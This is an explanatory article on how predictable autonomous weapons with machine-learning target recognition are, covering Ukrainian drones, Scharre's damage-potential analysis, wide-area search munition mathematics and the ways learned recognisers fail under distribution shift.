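# Predictability of autonomous weapons that use machine learning

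## What does it mean for a weapon to be predictable?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Armed forces have used a few kinds for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) gives as examples the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range; the Aegis system on American warships; the Patriot air-defence missile; and loitering munitions of the Harpy type, which circle over an area until a target appears. Newer weapons increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. People who debate these weapons widely agree that they should be predictable, but *Mystery Machines* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), 2020) observes that it is less clear what "predictable" means.

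### Who approves the attack

Such systems are usually classified by what a person can still do while the machine works. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, distinguished three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. In supervised operation, it continues unless the person watching it intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch and intervene in time. Scharre's example is a household thermostat, whose owner finds out whether it worked on coming home.

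A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. Supervised and fully autonomous weapons both select their own targets, meaning that the software's output settles which object the weapon hits, but a person can stop only the supervised kind. In practice, the three types differ in how long a fault can run before someone corrects it. The longer it runs, the more harm it can do, and Scharre calls the amount of harm possible "damage potential".

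### One drone, step by step

A test flight outside Kyiv, which reporters watched for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), shows the steps of an attack in order. The drone, a Lupynis-10-TFL-1 from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, carried no explosive. A pilot steered it with a control stick while watching its video on a monitor. He selected a target, a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and a red flash signalled that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the on-board computer flew the drone to the car, as it does for the last 500 metres of such a flight.

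A camera first turns the scene into pixels. A neural network, which the company trained on hours of combat footage, then recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects in them, and the pilot chooses a target. The pilot also navigated on this flight, but other Ukrainian drones use software that finds their position without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. During the attack, the drone keeps the target in view and steers towards it until impact. This stage is automated mainly so that it can continue after jamming has cut the radio link.

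Recognition is the only step that clearly uses machine learning. Map-matching and target-tracking can use trained networks or older, hand-written image-processing methods, and "computer vision" covers both. A learned component could also choose targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that this kind of image-recognition software can be used to navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. He thinks drones that designate their own targets are conceivable some years from now.

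The Lupynis is semi-autonomous, because Professor picked the car. But the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than that suggests. In Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a similar guidance system. He said it was trained on motorcycles, cars and so on, and that if he sets a point while still two or three kilometres from a car, the system will adjust to the car. The pilot gives a rough location, and the software selects the object. An expert whom the Ukrainian agency UNN interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication* said an operator could guide a drone to the right area, lose contact, and leave it to search for and identify the target independently. That drone would be an autonomous weapon, though it might have the same airframe and recogniser as a semi-autonomous one.

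The share of the work that software does is also not much help in deciding whether a weapon is autonomous. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the engagement automated. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) put the human share at a single click in its headline. The interceptor is semi-autonomous if that click approves the target, but autonomous if the click only launches the interceptor and software finds the Shahed. The figure would be 95% in either case.

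### Written rules and trained networks

Autonomy and learning are separate properties. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) defines autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best way of achieving them. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by fixed rules has considerable autonomy but does no learning. The Lupynis has very little autonomy, even though it uses a learned recogniser.

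If a weapon follows a written rule, people can read the rule to learn what will set it off. For example, a ship's defensive gun might fire at any object that approaches above a certain speed and at a certain angle. The operator can check whether a flock of birds or a friendly helicopter would meet those conditions. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) says that operators of older autonomous systems have a fair chance of understanding what might trigger them, because the target profiles are fixed and simple, typically munitions in the sky. The operator of such a system is also usually beside the weapon and can switch it off when the surroundings change.

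In machine learning, developers give a system a goal and many examples instead of writing its rules. A 2018 primer for diplomats, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, describes the common method using an image recogniser. The recogniser passes signals from a picture's pixels through layers of connected artificial neurons and puts out a label. Before training, its labels are worthless. People supply correctly labelled pictures, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections to make the network's total error on those pictures small, without anyone specifying that a tank has a turret. The network can be written as a function f(x, w), where x is the image and w stands for all the connection strengths.

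Ukraine's defence ministry says that its Avengers Labs platform offers developers 5 million annotated battlefield frames, showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. ImageNet, the best-known civilian collection, has 14 million images, according to the primer. Ukraine has even more raw footage. The drone writer David Hambling told Forces News that it amounted to 228 years of video in 2024.

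A trained network is a long list of numbers and keeps none of its training pictures, although pilots and analysts sometimes speak of a drone's "memory bank" or of software that compares the camera image with stored examples. An engineer can read the whole list and still not learn from it what the network will identify as a tank. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if someone with enough skill and time could understand it, but the user lacks the skill, the model has too many connections, or the developers retrain it every few weeks, before a review can be finished. It is opaque in principle if the developers are no better placed to understand it than the users. Wood and Rebera think that virtually every system trained on large amounts of data is opaque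 in both ways.

The buyer of a learned component gets a score instead of a readable rule. According to the ministry, Avengers Labs detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in its video streams. That figure is useful, but a buyer can't tell from it which 30% the software misses, or whether the misses are scattered or all of one kind, such as vehicles under netting.

Mary Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, calls an AI system completely predictable if it always produces the same output for the same input. Many image recognisers meet this definition once their developers freeze the connection strengths, so they are not random. But it is the wrong test for a weapon, because a drone's camera hardly ever delivers the same pixels twice, and knowing that a network would repeat its answer to an old frame is little help in predicting its answer to a new one.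 The system can work exactly as its makers built it and still surprise them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, calls this the "predictability problem", a term it credits to Taddeo and colleagues.

How much an unpredictable error matters depends on what the recogniser is connected to. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using one that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons nobody could have guessed. If the system only alerts staff, someone checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. In an autonomous weapon, the same error could lead to an attack, perhaps beyond radio range, where no one can stop it.

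### How common learned components are in 2026

Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rules-based, though she gave no count. Her statement fits older weapons, and until recently it fitted drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that Russia and Ukraine had both run into difficulties with machine-learning drones. By the end of that year Ukraine had deployed dozens of AI guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, according to Telegraph India. Each side was building several million drones a year, so those with AI guidance were probably a small fraction.

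Newer evidence points to fast growth from that base. In August 2026, ArmyInform's *Smart Weapons* reported more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in Ukrainian use, about 200 domestic companies making AI-enabled drones, and an official aim of putting machine vision in all of them. By September, successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Trench Art, a publication on the war, dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 in short-range drones and to 2026 in longer-range fixed-wing drones. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports a Ukrainian air force colonel as saying that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 uses machine vision to recognise and track targets, but that the extent of Russia's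 use of AI is hard to assess.

Cummings may well still be right about the world's arsenals as a whole, but her statement is out of date for the drones now flying in Ukraine. How far out of date is unclear, because the official figures cover products, companies and growth but not the share of drones that carry a learned component. The 70 systems also include some, such as optical stabilisers, that need no learning. The spread of learned recognition is also distinct from the spread of autonomous weapons. The ministry maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on target and attack, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical in decisions to engage.

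### Three senses of "predictable"

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study by Arthur Holland Michel (2020), is the usual starting point for defining predictability. It distinguishes three senses of the term, and a weapon can be predictable in one sense but unpredictable in another.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or earlier use. In the Ukrainian ministry's 2026 trial, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts earned a pass. A drone that passed is technically predictable if it still hits at about the same rate when an enemy has draped the vehicle in netting and is driving it through smoke. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel warned that users cannot always expect such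 consistency, because the data a system encounters in the field differs from the data its developers had.

Operational predictability is the extent to which anyone can foresee a system's individual actions on a mission. Professor's flight was highly predictable in this sense because he knew that the drone would go to the car he had picked. If he had instead released it to search ten kilometres of road for military vehicles, he could not have said which vehicle it would attack, or where or when, even if it found and hit vehicles at exactly the rate it showed in testing. Engineering cannot remove this uncertainty, because people send out a weapon that searches when they do not know where the targets are.

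The third sense, predictability of effects, is how far anyone can foresee the consequences of using a given system in a given place. Professor could foresee the drone's path to the car without knowing who was inside it, or who would be standing by the road when it arrived. Effects can also be foreseeable when movements are not. Cummings mentions robot vacuum cleaners that change direction with no apparent logic, so their movements are nearly impossible to foresee, yet they cover the whole floor and leave it clean. Whether any weapon can combine unforeseeable movements with foreseeable effects depends heavily on what else is in the area where it is used.

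Two people can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is predictable. An engineer will call a drone predictable if its hit rate is stable, but an officer who is asked which vehicle it will strike this evening will disagree.

### Why reliability is something else

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. It differs from predictability because a weapon can fail rarely but in ways its users cannot anticipate. The two are easy to confuse because a weapon that never failed would be both reliable and predictable.

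Suppose two weapons each fail on average once in 100 uses. The first always fails in fog, which is present in one use in 100, and never fails otherwise. The second fails in no pattern that anyone has found. A table of reliability figures would list both at 99%.

A commander who knows that the first weapon fails in fog can avoid using it on foggy days, which prevents all ten failures by giving up ten uses in 1,000. The commander can't observe anything beforehand that shows when the second weapon will fail, so can only cancel uses at random. Cancelling ten prevents 0.1 failures on average, and the remaining 990 uses still produce an average of 9.9. The chance of at least one failure in any 100 uses of the second weapon is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The first weapon's probability of failure is 1 in fog and 0 otherwise, while the second's is 0.01 whatever the commander knows.

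The 99% figure also depends on the conditions in which the weapon is used. If the army moves the first weapon to a coast with fog on 30 days in 100 and uses it regardless, it will fail 30 times in 100, even though the weapon itself has not changed. The second weapon's failures have no known pattern, but they may have a trigger that nobody has found, such as some combination of shadow and paint. In a place where that combination is common, the failure rate could jump without warning.

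Holland Michel had failures of this second kind in mind when he said, in a 2021 release from UNIDIR, that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is fair for the failure modes that testing misses, but it is too strong as a general description, since testers do find some failure modes and operators can then avoid them.

### Predictable to whom

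In both examples the answer depended on what the commander knew, as it does generally. Spazian and colleagues conclude that predictability depends on the environment and on how well the person concerned can understand the system, so it is neither static nor universally measurable.

A tester runs a weapon many times under recorded conditions and looks for a stable success rate. A commander has to decide on a single flight over a particular village, and cannot tell from a 99% success rate whether that flight will be one of the failures. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that works on the control of weapons, emphasises these human users, who must use a system appropriately in a specific context. The commander may also know less than the developer. If the company has noticed that its recogniser performs poorly at dusk but the unit never learns this, the weapon is less predictable to the commander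 than to the company.

Civilians near the fighting, by contrast, need to know which objects and behaviour draw an attack, so that they can avoid both. If a weapon's recogniser was trained on pictures of cars and motorcycles, this is urgent for anyone who owns either. But no army will publish this information, because the enemy would read it too.

The owner also wants the weapon to be unpredictable to the enemy. An opponent who learns of the fog weapon's weakness will move in fog. The knowledge that lets the owner use the weapon safely also helps an enemy evade it, so the owner has good reason to keep it secret. Some kinds of unpredictability don't reduce the owner's control. For example, a drone can vary its route and arrival time at random while the list of things it may attack stays fixed. Its operators don't need to know its next turn, but they do need to know what it will treat as a target,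 even if making that unpredictable would confuse the enemy.

### The limits of known behaviour

Learned or autonomous weapons can be hard to predict without behaving erratically. In his study, Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon performs its basic functions properly under most operating conditions, and he grants that in normal conditions such systems may well do better than people. He worries that as a weapon becomes more complex, its operators find it harder to know the boundaries of its behaviour, and so to say under what conditions it will fail, even if those conditions are rare.

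This matters because, under Scharre's definition, a person who cannot supervise a machine in real time controls it by predicting accurately what it will do in the place of use, including when it will fail, and by correcting it when it does something else. Accurate prediction lets the operator avoid using the machine where it would fail. An operator who knows the weapon's ordinary behaviour very well, but not when that behaviour will stop, can predict only part of what it will do and may not realise this. If its makers had tested the fog weapon only during one dry summer, for example, they would have recorded no failures.

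## Why are a weapon's effects harder to foresee when it chooses its own targets?

The same undiscovered fault in a recogniser can do much more harm in one weapon than in another, depending on how long the weapon can keep attacking before someone stops it and how many objects it meets that it could mistake for targets. Both usually increase when software picks the target instead of a person, even if the makers have measured the recogniser's error rate correctly.

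### From a fault to damage

Scharre divides the risk of an autonomous system into the probability that it fails and the consequences if it does. He defines failure as the system no longer doing what its operator intended, whether because of a bug, a broken part, an enemy's trick or unfamiliar surroundings.

He first considers "inherent hazard", the harm that could follow if the machine did its task wrongly. This depends on the task and the place. A self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that targets people is, other things being equal, more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars.

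A failure can also last longer when a weapon chooses its own targets. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator can refuse the next attack after one bad strike. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and get a command through, and the weapon may keep attacking in the meantime. The faster it attacks, the less the supervisor's ability to intervene helps. Scharre compares this to a car with a steering wheel that the passenger can grab. An attentive passenger makes the car safer at low speed, but for an inattentive one in dense motorway traffic the wheel is "merely the illusion of control". If no command can reach the weapon, the failure lasts until the weapon finishes its task or runs out of ammunition.

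A weapon's potential damage also depends on its ammunition and geographic reach. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

Scharre gives no formula for damage potential, but the number of wrong attacks one weapon can make is at most the smallest of three numbers: the shots it carries, the shots it can fire before someone stops it, and the objects within its reach that it would mistake for targets. If a drone carries six missiles and fires one every five minutes, and its supervisor needs 20 minutes to halt it, it can make at most four wrong attacks. If jamming cuts the radio link, it can make up to six. If the ground crew loaded only two missiles, the limit is two in either case. The crew knows how many missiles it loaded and can estimate how long a halt would take, but it usually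 knows much less about how many objects the drone would mistake for targets.

Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon could fail less often than a human-controlled one and still be more dangerous. It would not necessarily do more harm on average. Suppose the autonomous weapon fails on one mission in 1,000 and makes six wrong attacks when it does, while the human-controlled weapon fails on one mission in 100 and makes one wrong attack. The autonomous weapon does less harm over many missions, but any one mission could result in as many as six wrong attacks, compared with at most one for the human-controlled weapon. Its effects are therefore harder to foresee for a commander planning a single mission.

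### One fault in four anti-radar weapons

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, and the Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition, are real. The other two are hypothetical drones that differ only in whether a person must approve each strike. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and the same targeting software, which has a fault that makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The flight times below are his figures from 2016.

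| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time in flight | Wrong attacks before anyone can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One, close to the aim point |
| Harpy | Software, during flight | Over 2.5 hours | One, anywhere in the search area |
| Drone that needs approval | A person, from what the drone reports | Hours for the drone, minutes for its missile | One, close to the approved target |
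| Drone that needs no approval | Software, during flight | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The fault matters in a HARM only if a wrong object is in the sensor's view during the few minutes the sensor is active. If the missile hits something it should not have, the operator can stop firing HARMs.

A Harpy can also destroy only one thing, and Scharre assumes its warhead is the same size. But it stays in the air more than 30 times as long and searches a wide area, so it is more likely to come across something that triggers the fault. Its operator can stop launching Harpies but may be unable to recall those already flying.

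The drone that needs approval can search as widely as the Harpy, but its damage potential is close to the HARM's. When it finds what its software takes for an enemy radar, it sends the data back, perhaps with an image of the object and its surroundings. A controller who sees a civilian airport in the image can refuse. Scharre notes that this protection depends on the controller having enough information to judge and not merely clicking "yes". If the controller approves a bad target, one missile flies at one place, and the controller can take more care over the next request or stop altogether.

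The last drone has no such check, so it could fire every missile it carries at the wrong objects, perhaps over thousands of miles, before returning to base.

A wide search produces a high damage potential only when the weapon can also attack what it finds without an operator's approval. The two drones may differ only in policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, as able to carry out the whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. If an army dropped that rule, the drone's damage potential would rise without any change to its recogniser.

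### The same recogniser among different objects

Even a recogniser that performs exactly as its makers measured can give very different results in different places.

For example, a recogniser might accept 95% of the real targets it sees and wrongly accept 1% of everything else (these numbers are invented). An army first aims the weapon at a known site that contains one target and one other object, such as a parked lorry. On average the recogniser accepts 0.95 targets and 0.01 other objects, so about 99% of what it accepts is a target (0.95 ÷ 0.96).

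The army then sends the same weapon to search an area with 1,000 objects, of which five are targets. On average, the recogniser accepts 4.75 of the five targets and 9.95 of the 995 other objects. Now only about 32% of the objects it accepts are targets (4.75 ÷ 14.70). If the weapon meets the objects in random order and attacks the first one it accepts, it will hit a non-target about two times in three.

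The recogniser's data sheet would show the same 95% and 1% in both cases, but the mix of objects is different. When the recogniser accepts an object, the odds that the object is a target are multiplied by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01). At the known site, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 95 to 1. In the search area, they start at 5 to 995 and end at roughly 1 to 2. To reach 95 to 1 in the search area, the recogniser would have to wrongly accept about one non-target in 20,000 instead of one in 100.

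The odds at the known site start so high because an analyst or a pilot has already looked at the place and concluded that there is a target in it, so the recogniser only has to confirm this. In the search area, the recogniser has to distinguish targets from everything else without that help. People can pick the wrong site too, and then the 99% no longer applies.

A weapon that searches for its own targets can still select mostly real ones when the area contains few other objects. In a stretch of sea with only five targets and five other objects, about 99% of what the recogniser accepts is a target. Scharre thinks that armies could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully, within tight limits, against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea.

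Military engineers worked on this problem long before today's drones. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) set out the mathematics for munitions that search an area and destroy themselves in attacking. The US military was then developing several, including LOCAAS, a small Lockheed Martin munition meant to search for mobile ground targets. That programme was cancelled (Military Periscope, *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*).

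Jacques begins with the false-attack rate, α, which is the expected number of false attacks per square kilometre searched:

α = η × p

Suppose objects that the recogniser could mistake for targets are scattered at random, with η of them per square kilometre, and the recogniser accepts each one it encounters with probability p. The probability of searching an area A without a false attack is then e^(−αA), where α = ηp. This probability falls exponentially as the area grows.

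In a search of 50 square kilometres, the area Jacques uses in one example, a munition with a false-attack rate of 0.001 per square kilometre has a 95% chance of making no false attack. The chance falls to 61% at a rate of 0.01 and to under 1% at 0.1. A false attack also uses up the munition. If there is one real target in the area, the chance that the munition reaches it before making a false attack is about 98%, 79% and 20% at the same three rates. Jacques reports that earlier analyses found the false-attack rate to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed.

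Only p is a property of the weapon, and engineers can estimate it by flying the sensor over test objects. η depends on the place and the kind of target. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than from one looking for a command van near a highway intersection. η is also only an average. Jacques complains that simulations too often use the same number of false targets in every run, when the real number varies from one area to the next. In the illustration above, the recogniser wrongly accepts an average of ten objects per search, but four or sixteen in a single search would not be surprising.

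A stricter recogniser attacks fewer false targets but also misses more real ones. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated the best setting for a single-use munition looking for one target among an average of 25 false ones. The setting most likely to hit the target gave a 53.5% chance of attacking it, a 31.8% chance of attacking something else, and about a 15% chance of attacking nothing. When they capped the chance of a false attack at 20%, the chance of hitting the target fell to 48.3%. These percentages come from equations with assumed values, not from flights, so they don't describe any actual weapon. But they show that the setting with the most hits can also send nearly a third of the munitions at the wrong thing.

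Kish and colleagues also let the setting change during the flight. If nothing limits false attacks, the munition does best by accepting objects as targets more readily as time runs out, which they call a "go for broke" tactic. Such a munition might fly past a lorry early in its search and attack an identical one near the end. The gain over a constant setting was small, at most 3.4% in their example, and under a strict cap on false attacks the best schedule was nearly constant.

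All of these calculations need a value for η, which is harder to find when the weapon uses a learned recogniser. Jacques describes a false target as something that could fool the recognition software, for instance because it has a similar size and shape to a real target. If the software matches simple shapes, an officer could count such objects in aerial photographs, but nobody may know which objects would fool a trained network. Wood and Rebera argue more generally that users who don't know what mistakes an opaque system could make may be unable to set limits on its use that would guard against them. For example, an officer who doesn't know that a recogniser confuses hay balers with artillery has no reason to keep it away from farms at harvest time.

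### What the commander decides

An operator needs a known or likely radar as a target before firing a HARM. The operator can therefore consider whether that particular radar is worth destroying, whether it stands in a town, and how close the nearest civilians are. The missile's software does not assess any of this, but it does not need to, because a person did so before launch.

As Scharre describes it, someone who launches a Harpy judges the military need for attacking radars, and the likely harm to civilians, across a wide area rather than for each radar. That judgment may be sound on average but wrong about the radar the Harpy finds. Suppose an army knows of ten enemy radars in a district, nine in open country and one on the roof of a hospital. A commander choosing individual targets would attack the nine and leave the tenth, but one who sends a weapon to attack "radars in this district"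 accepts some chance of hitting the hospital. Perfect target recognition would not remove this risk, because the object on the roof is an enemy radar.

The commander also no longer knows when the attack will happen, and so can't know what the conditions will be at that moment. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists changes after launch, both in the surroundings and in the context for using lethal force, among the possible causes of failure. A road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees an hour later, or the two sides may have agreed a ceasefire. The paper therefore counts harm to people at a time or place the weapon's users did not intend as an accident, even if they did intend to harm those people. Such changes can happen for about four and a half minutes after a HARM is launched, and for more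 than two and a half hours after a Harpy is launched.

Autonomous weapons that can return to base could also attack before their owners have decided to fight. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use lethal force, because it does not come back and so cannot be sent on patrol. A drone that can return might patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun. If it attacked a radar there, it might have correctly recognised a type of target that the army would attack in wartime, even though its owners did not intend to start a war. Scharre says that using a drone in this way could delegate to it the decision to begin hostilities.

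The line between a particular target and a class of targets is not always sharp. Under the Pentagon's definition, quoted in Just Security, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In the article's example, a brigade sends drones to attack a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

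If the tanks move while the weapon is in flight, the commander's choice of a particular target becomes a choice of a class of targets, without anyone having decided on the change. The weapon is probably also more likely to hit the wrong thing. Nearly everything in the formation was a tank when it was in the open, but if the tanks have taken cover in a village, the recogniser has to distinguish them from tractors, lorries and sheds.

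### Mines and homing missiles

Armies have long used weapons without knowing exactly whom they would hit. A landmine explodes when something sets it off, perhaps years after it was laid, without anyone approving the attack. A homing missile steers itself for the last part of its flight and can lock onto the wrong object. These examples raise the question of whether an autonomous weapon's effects are any harder to foresee.

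Mines are closely comparable to weapons that choose their own targets. Whoever lays a mine chooses a class of victims, such as anything heavy enough to press the plate, without knowing who the victim will be or when the mine will go off. But a mine stays where it is, so its owners can record its position and fence off the field, and an engineer can say what weight will trigger it. A Harpy's owners know within a few hours when it will attack, but not where. Mines can stay active for years, so there is little reason to think that uncertainty about when they will go off is harmless.

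Scharre credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with the observation that an autonomous weapon that has stopped responding to commands could cause serious trouble without attacking anything, because people would have to stay away from it. It would in effect be an accidental minefield, covering a much wider area than a real one.

Homing missiles differ from weapons that search for their own targets only in degree, as the objection says. A HARM in its last minutes also attacks whatever its sensor identifies as a target. But the area it covers (Jacques's A) is very small, so the expected number of false attacks is low even with a mediocre recogniser, and someone has usually checked what is in that area. A weapon that searches hundreds of square kilometres may use the same sensor, but it examines many more objects, and its operator knows much less about each.

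The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US rules for autonomous weapons, excludes mines but covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

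The Harpy is a better precedent than mines or homing missiles. It dates from the early 1990s and, according to Just Security, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, so weapons have been able to search for a class of targets for at least three decades. But the Harpy looks for radar transmissions, and few objects in most landscapes transmit like an air-defence radar, so its η is low almost everywhere. A weapon with a learned recogniser can search for vehicles or people by their appearance, and inhabited places contain many of both. The Harpy's record is therefore a poor guide to newer weapons such as Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets without an operator. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025.

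## How do learned target-recognition systems fail?

Jacques's formula for false attacks uses a fixed probability, p, that the recogniser accepts an object it should reject. In a learned recogniser, both p and the probability of accepting a real target change with the light, the weather, the viewing angle and whatever the enemy has done to the scene. A test therefore measures these probabilities only for the conditions in which it was run.

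### From pixels to a score

The last layer of an image recogniser puts out one raw number, z, for each label it can give. A common formula called softmax converts these into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of label i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all labels j)

Suppose a network with three labels produces the raw numbers 5 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 0 for "tractor". Its score for "tank" is 94.6%. A second network whose raw numbers are always twice as large (here 10, 4 and 0) ranks the labels in the same order and makes the same mistakes, but its score for "tank" is 99.7%.

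The formula does not take into account how often the network is right. The scores also have to add up to 100% whatever is in the picture, so when this network is shown a hay baler, it must split the 100% among tank, lorry and tractor. Many detectors score each label separately, or have an extra label for "none of these", so they can give a hay baler low scores for all three. Whether they do depends on their training pictures.

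A score of 90% is a probability of being right only if nine in ten objects with that score are labelled correctly. Engineers can check this on test pictures and rescale the scores until it holds, which is called calibration, but the rescaling is valid only for pictures like those in the test.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, trained three detectors to find people in aerial photographs of wilderness. Using the same set of photographs for all three, they chose the score threshold for each detector that best balanced missed people against false alarms. The thresholds were 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99. The detectors were about equally accurate, so if their scores had been probabilities, the thresholds should have been close together. An operator therefore can't interpret a score of 0.7 without knowing which detector produced it.

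### Unfamiliar conditions

Training makes a network's errors small on the training images, but it does not determine what the network does with other images, just as many curves can pass through the same ten points and differ elsewhere. A difference between the developers' data and the data a system receives in use is called distribution shift. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual causes in software that detects vehicles from the air: differences in environment, the layout of towns and roads, vehicle types, image resolution, lighting and camera angle.

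In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how much such changes can matter. They trained a detector on infrared pictures of vehicles, most of them taken from drones flying at 80 to 120 metres. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects, drawing accurate boxes around them and avoiding false alarms. The detector scored 63.3 on pictures from the same collections that it had not been trained on, 50.8 on a new collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on pictures from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres.

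Harder pictures probably explain part of that last drop. Adding real infrared pictures from the low-flying drones to the training set alone raised the score by almost 27 points, to 52.3, which is still well below 63.3.

To test the effects of weather, Vinaykumar and Kamasani, of Flower Mound High School, added simulated rain, smoke, dust and darkness to photographs. They kept each detector's threshold fixed because a crew in the air could not re-tune it. One detector, YOLOv11, found 89% of the people in clear low-altitude pictures, 86% in the heaviest rain, 39% in smoke, 6% in dust and none at simulated dusk. Smoke and dust reduced the pictures' contrast by almost the same amount, so an officer who knew the result for smoke and judged the dust by how hazy it looked would have greatly overestimated how many people the detector would find.

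Clear-weather scores also did not reliably predict which detector would perform best in worse conditions. In the clear wilderness photographs, the detector RT-DETR found slightly more people than another detector, Faster R-CNN. With about a third of the light, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people, while RT-DETR found none.

These detectors are designed for rescue work, not weapons, and the weather was simulated. As a check, Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night-time drone photographs, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The photographs showed lit city streets, unlike anything in the model's training set, so the setting had changed as well as the light.

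Many standard tests leave out bad weather. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), the main public video collections for tracking drones from the ground contain only recordings made in clear air, including those made at night. A company that tests an interceptor on them does not learn how it performs in fog. The measurements above cover light, weather and viewpoint, but not season or battle damage. A tank under snow, or one with its turret blown off, also differs from the usual training images, but any figure for the effect would be a guess.

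### Accidental cues

Radar researchers have documented a case quite similar to the well-known story of a neural network that seemed to find tanks in photographs but was really telling apart times of day. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the events in that story probably never happened.

MSTAR is a collection of radar images of military vehicles that two US defence research agencies released in the late 1990s. The images of any one type of vehicle often share the same background, so a network can do well by recognising the ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which removing the background from the images reduced a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Hiding the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%.

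The first of those figures may exaggerate the problem. A vehicle on a blank background is itself an unfamiliar image, so some of the fall could be ordinary distribution shift. Another experiment avoids this objection by training a network on the backgrounds alone, without the vehicle or its radar shadow. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that the network still identified the vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time in the usual version of the test, which has ten types of vehicle.

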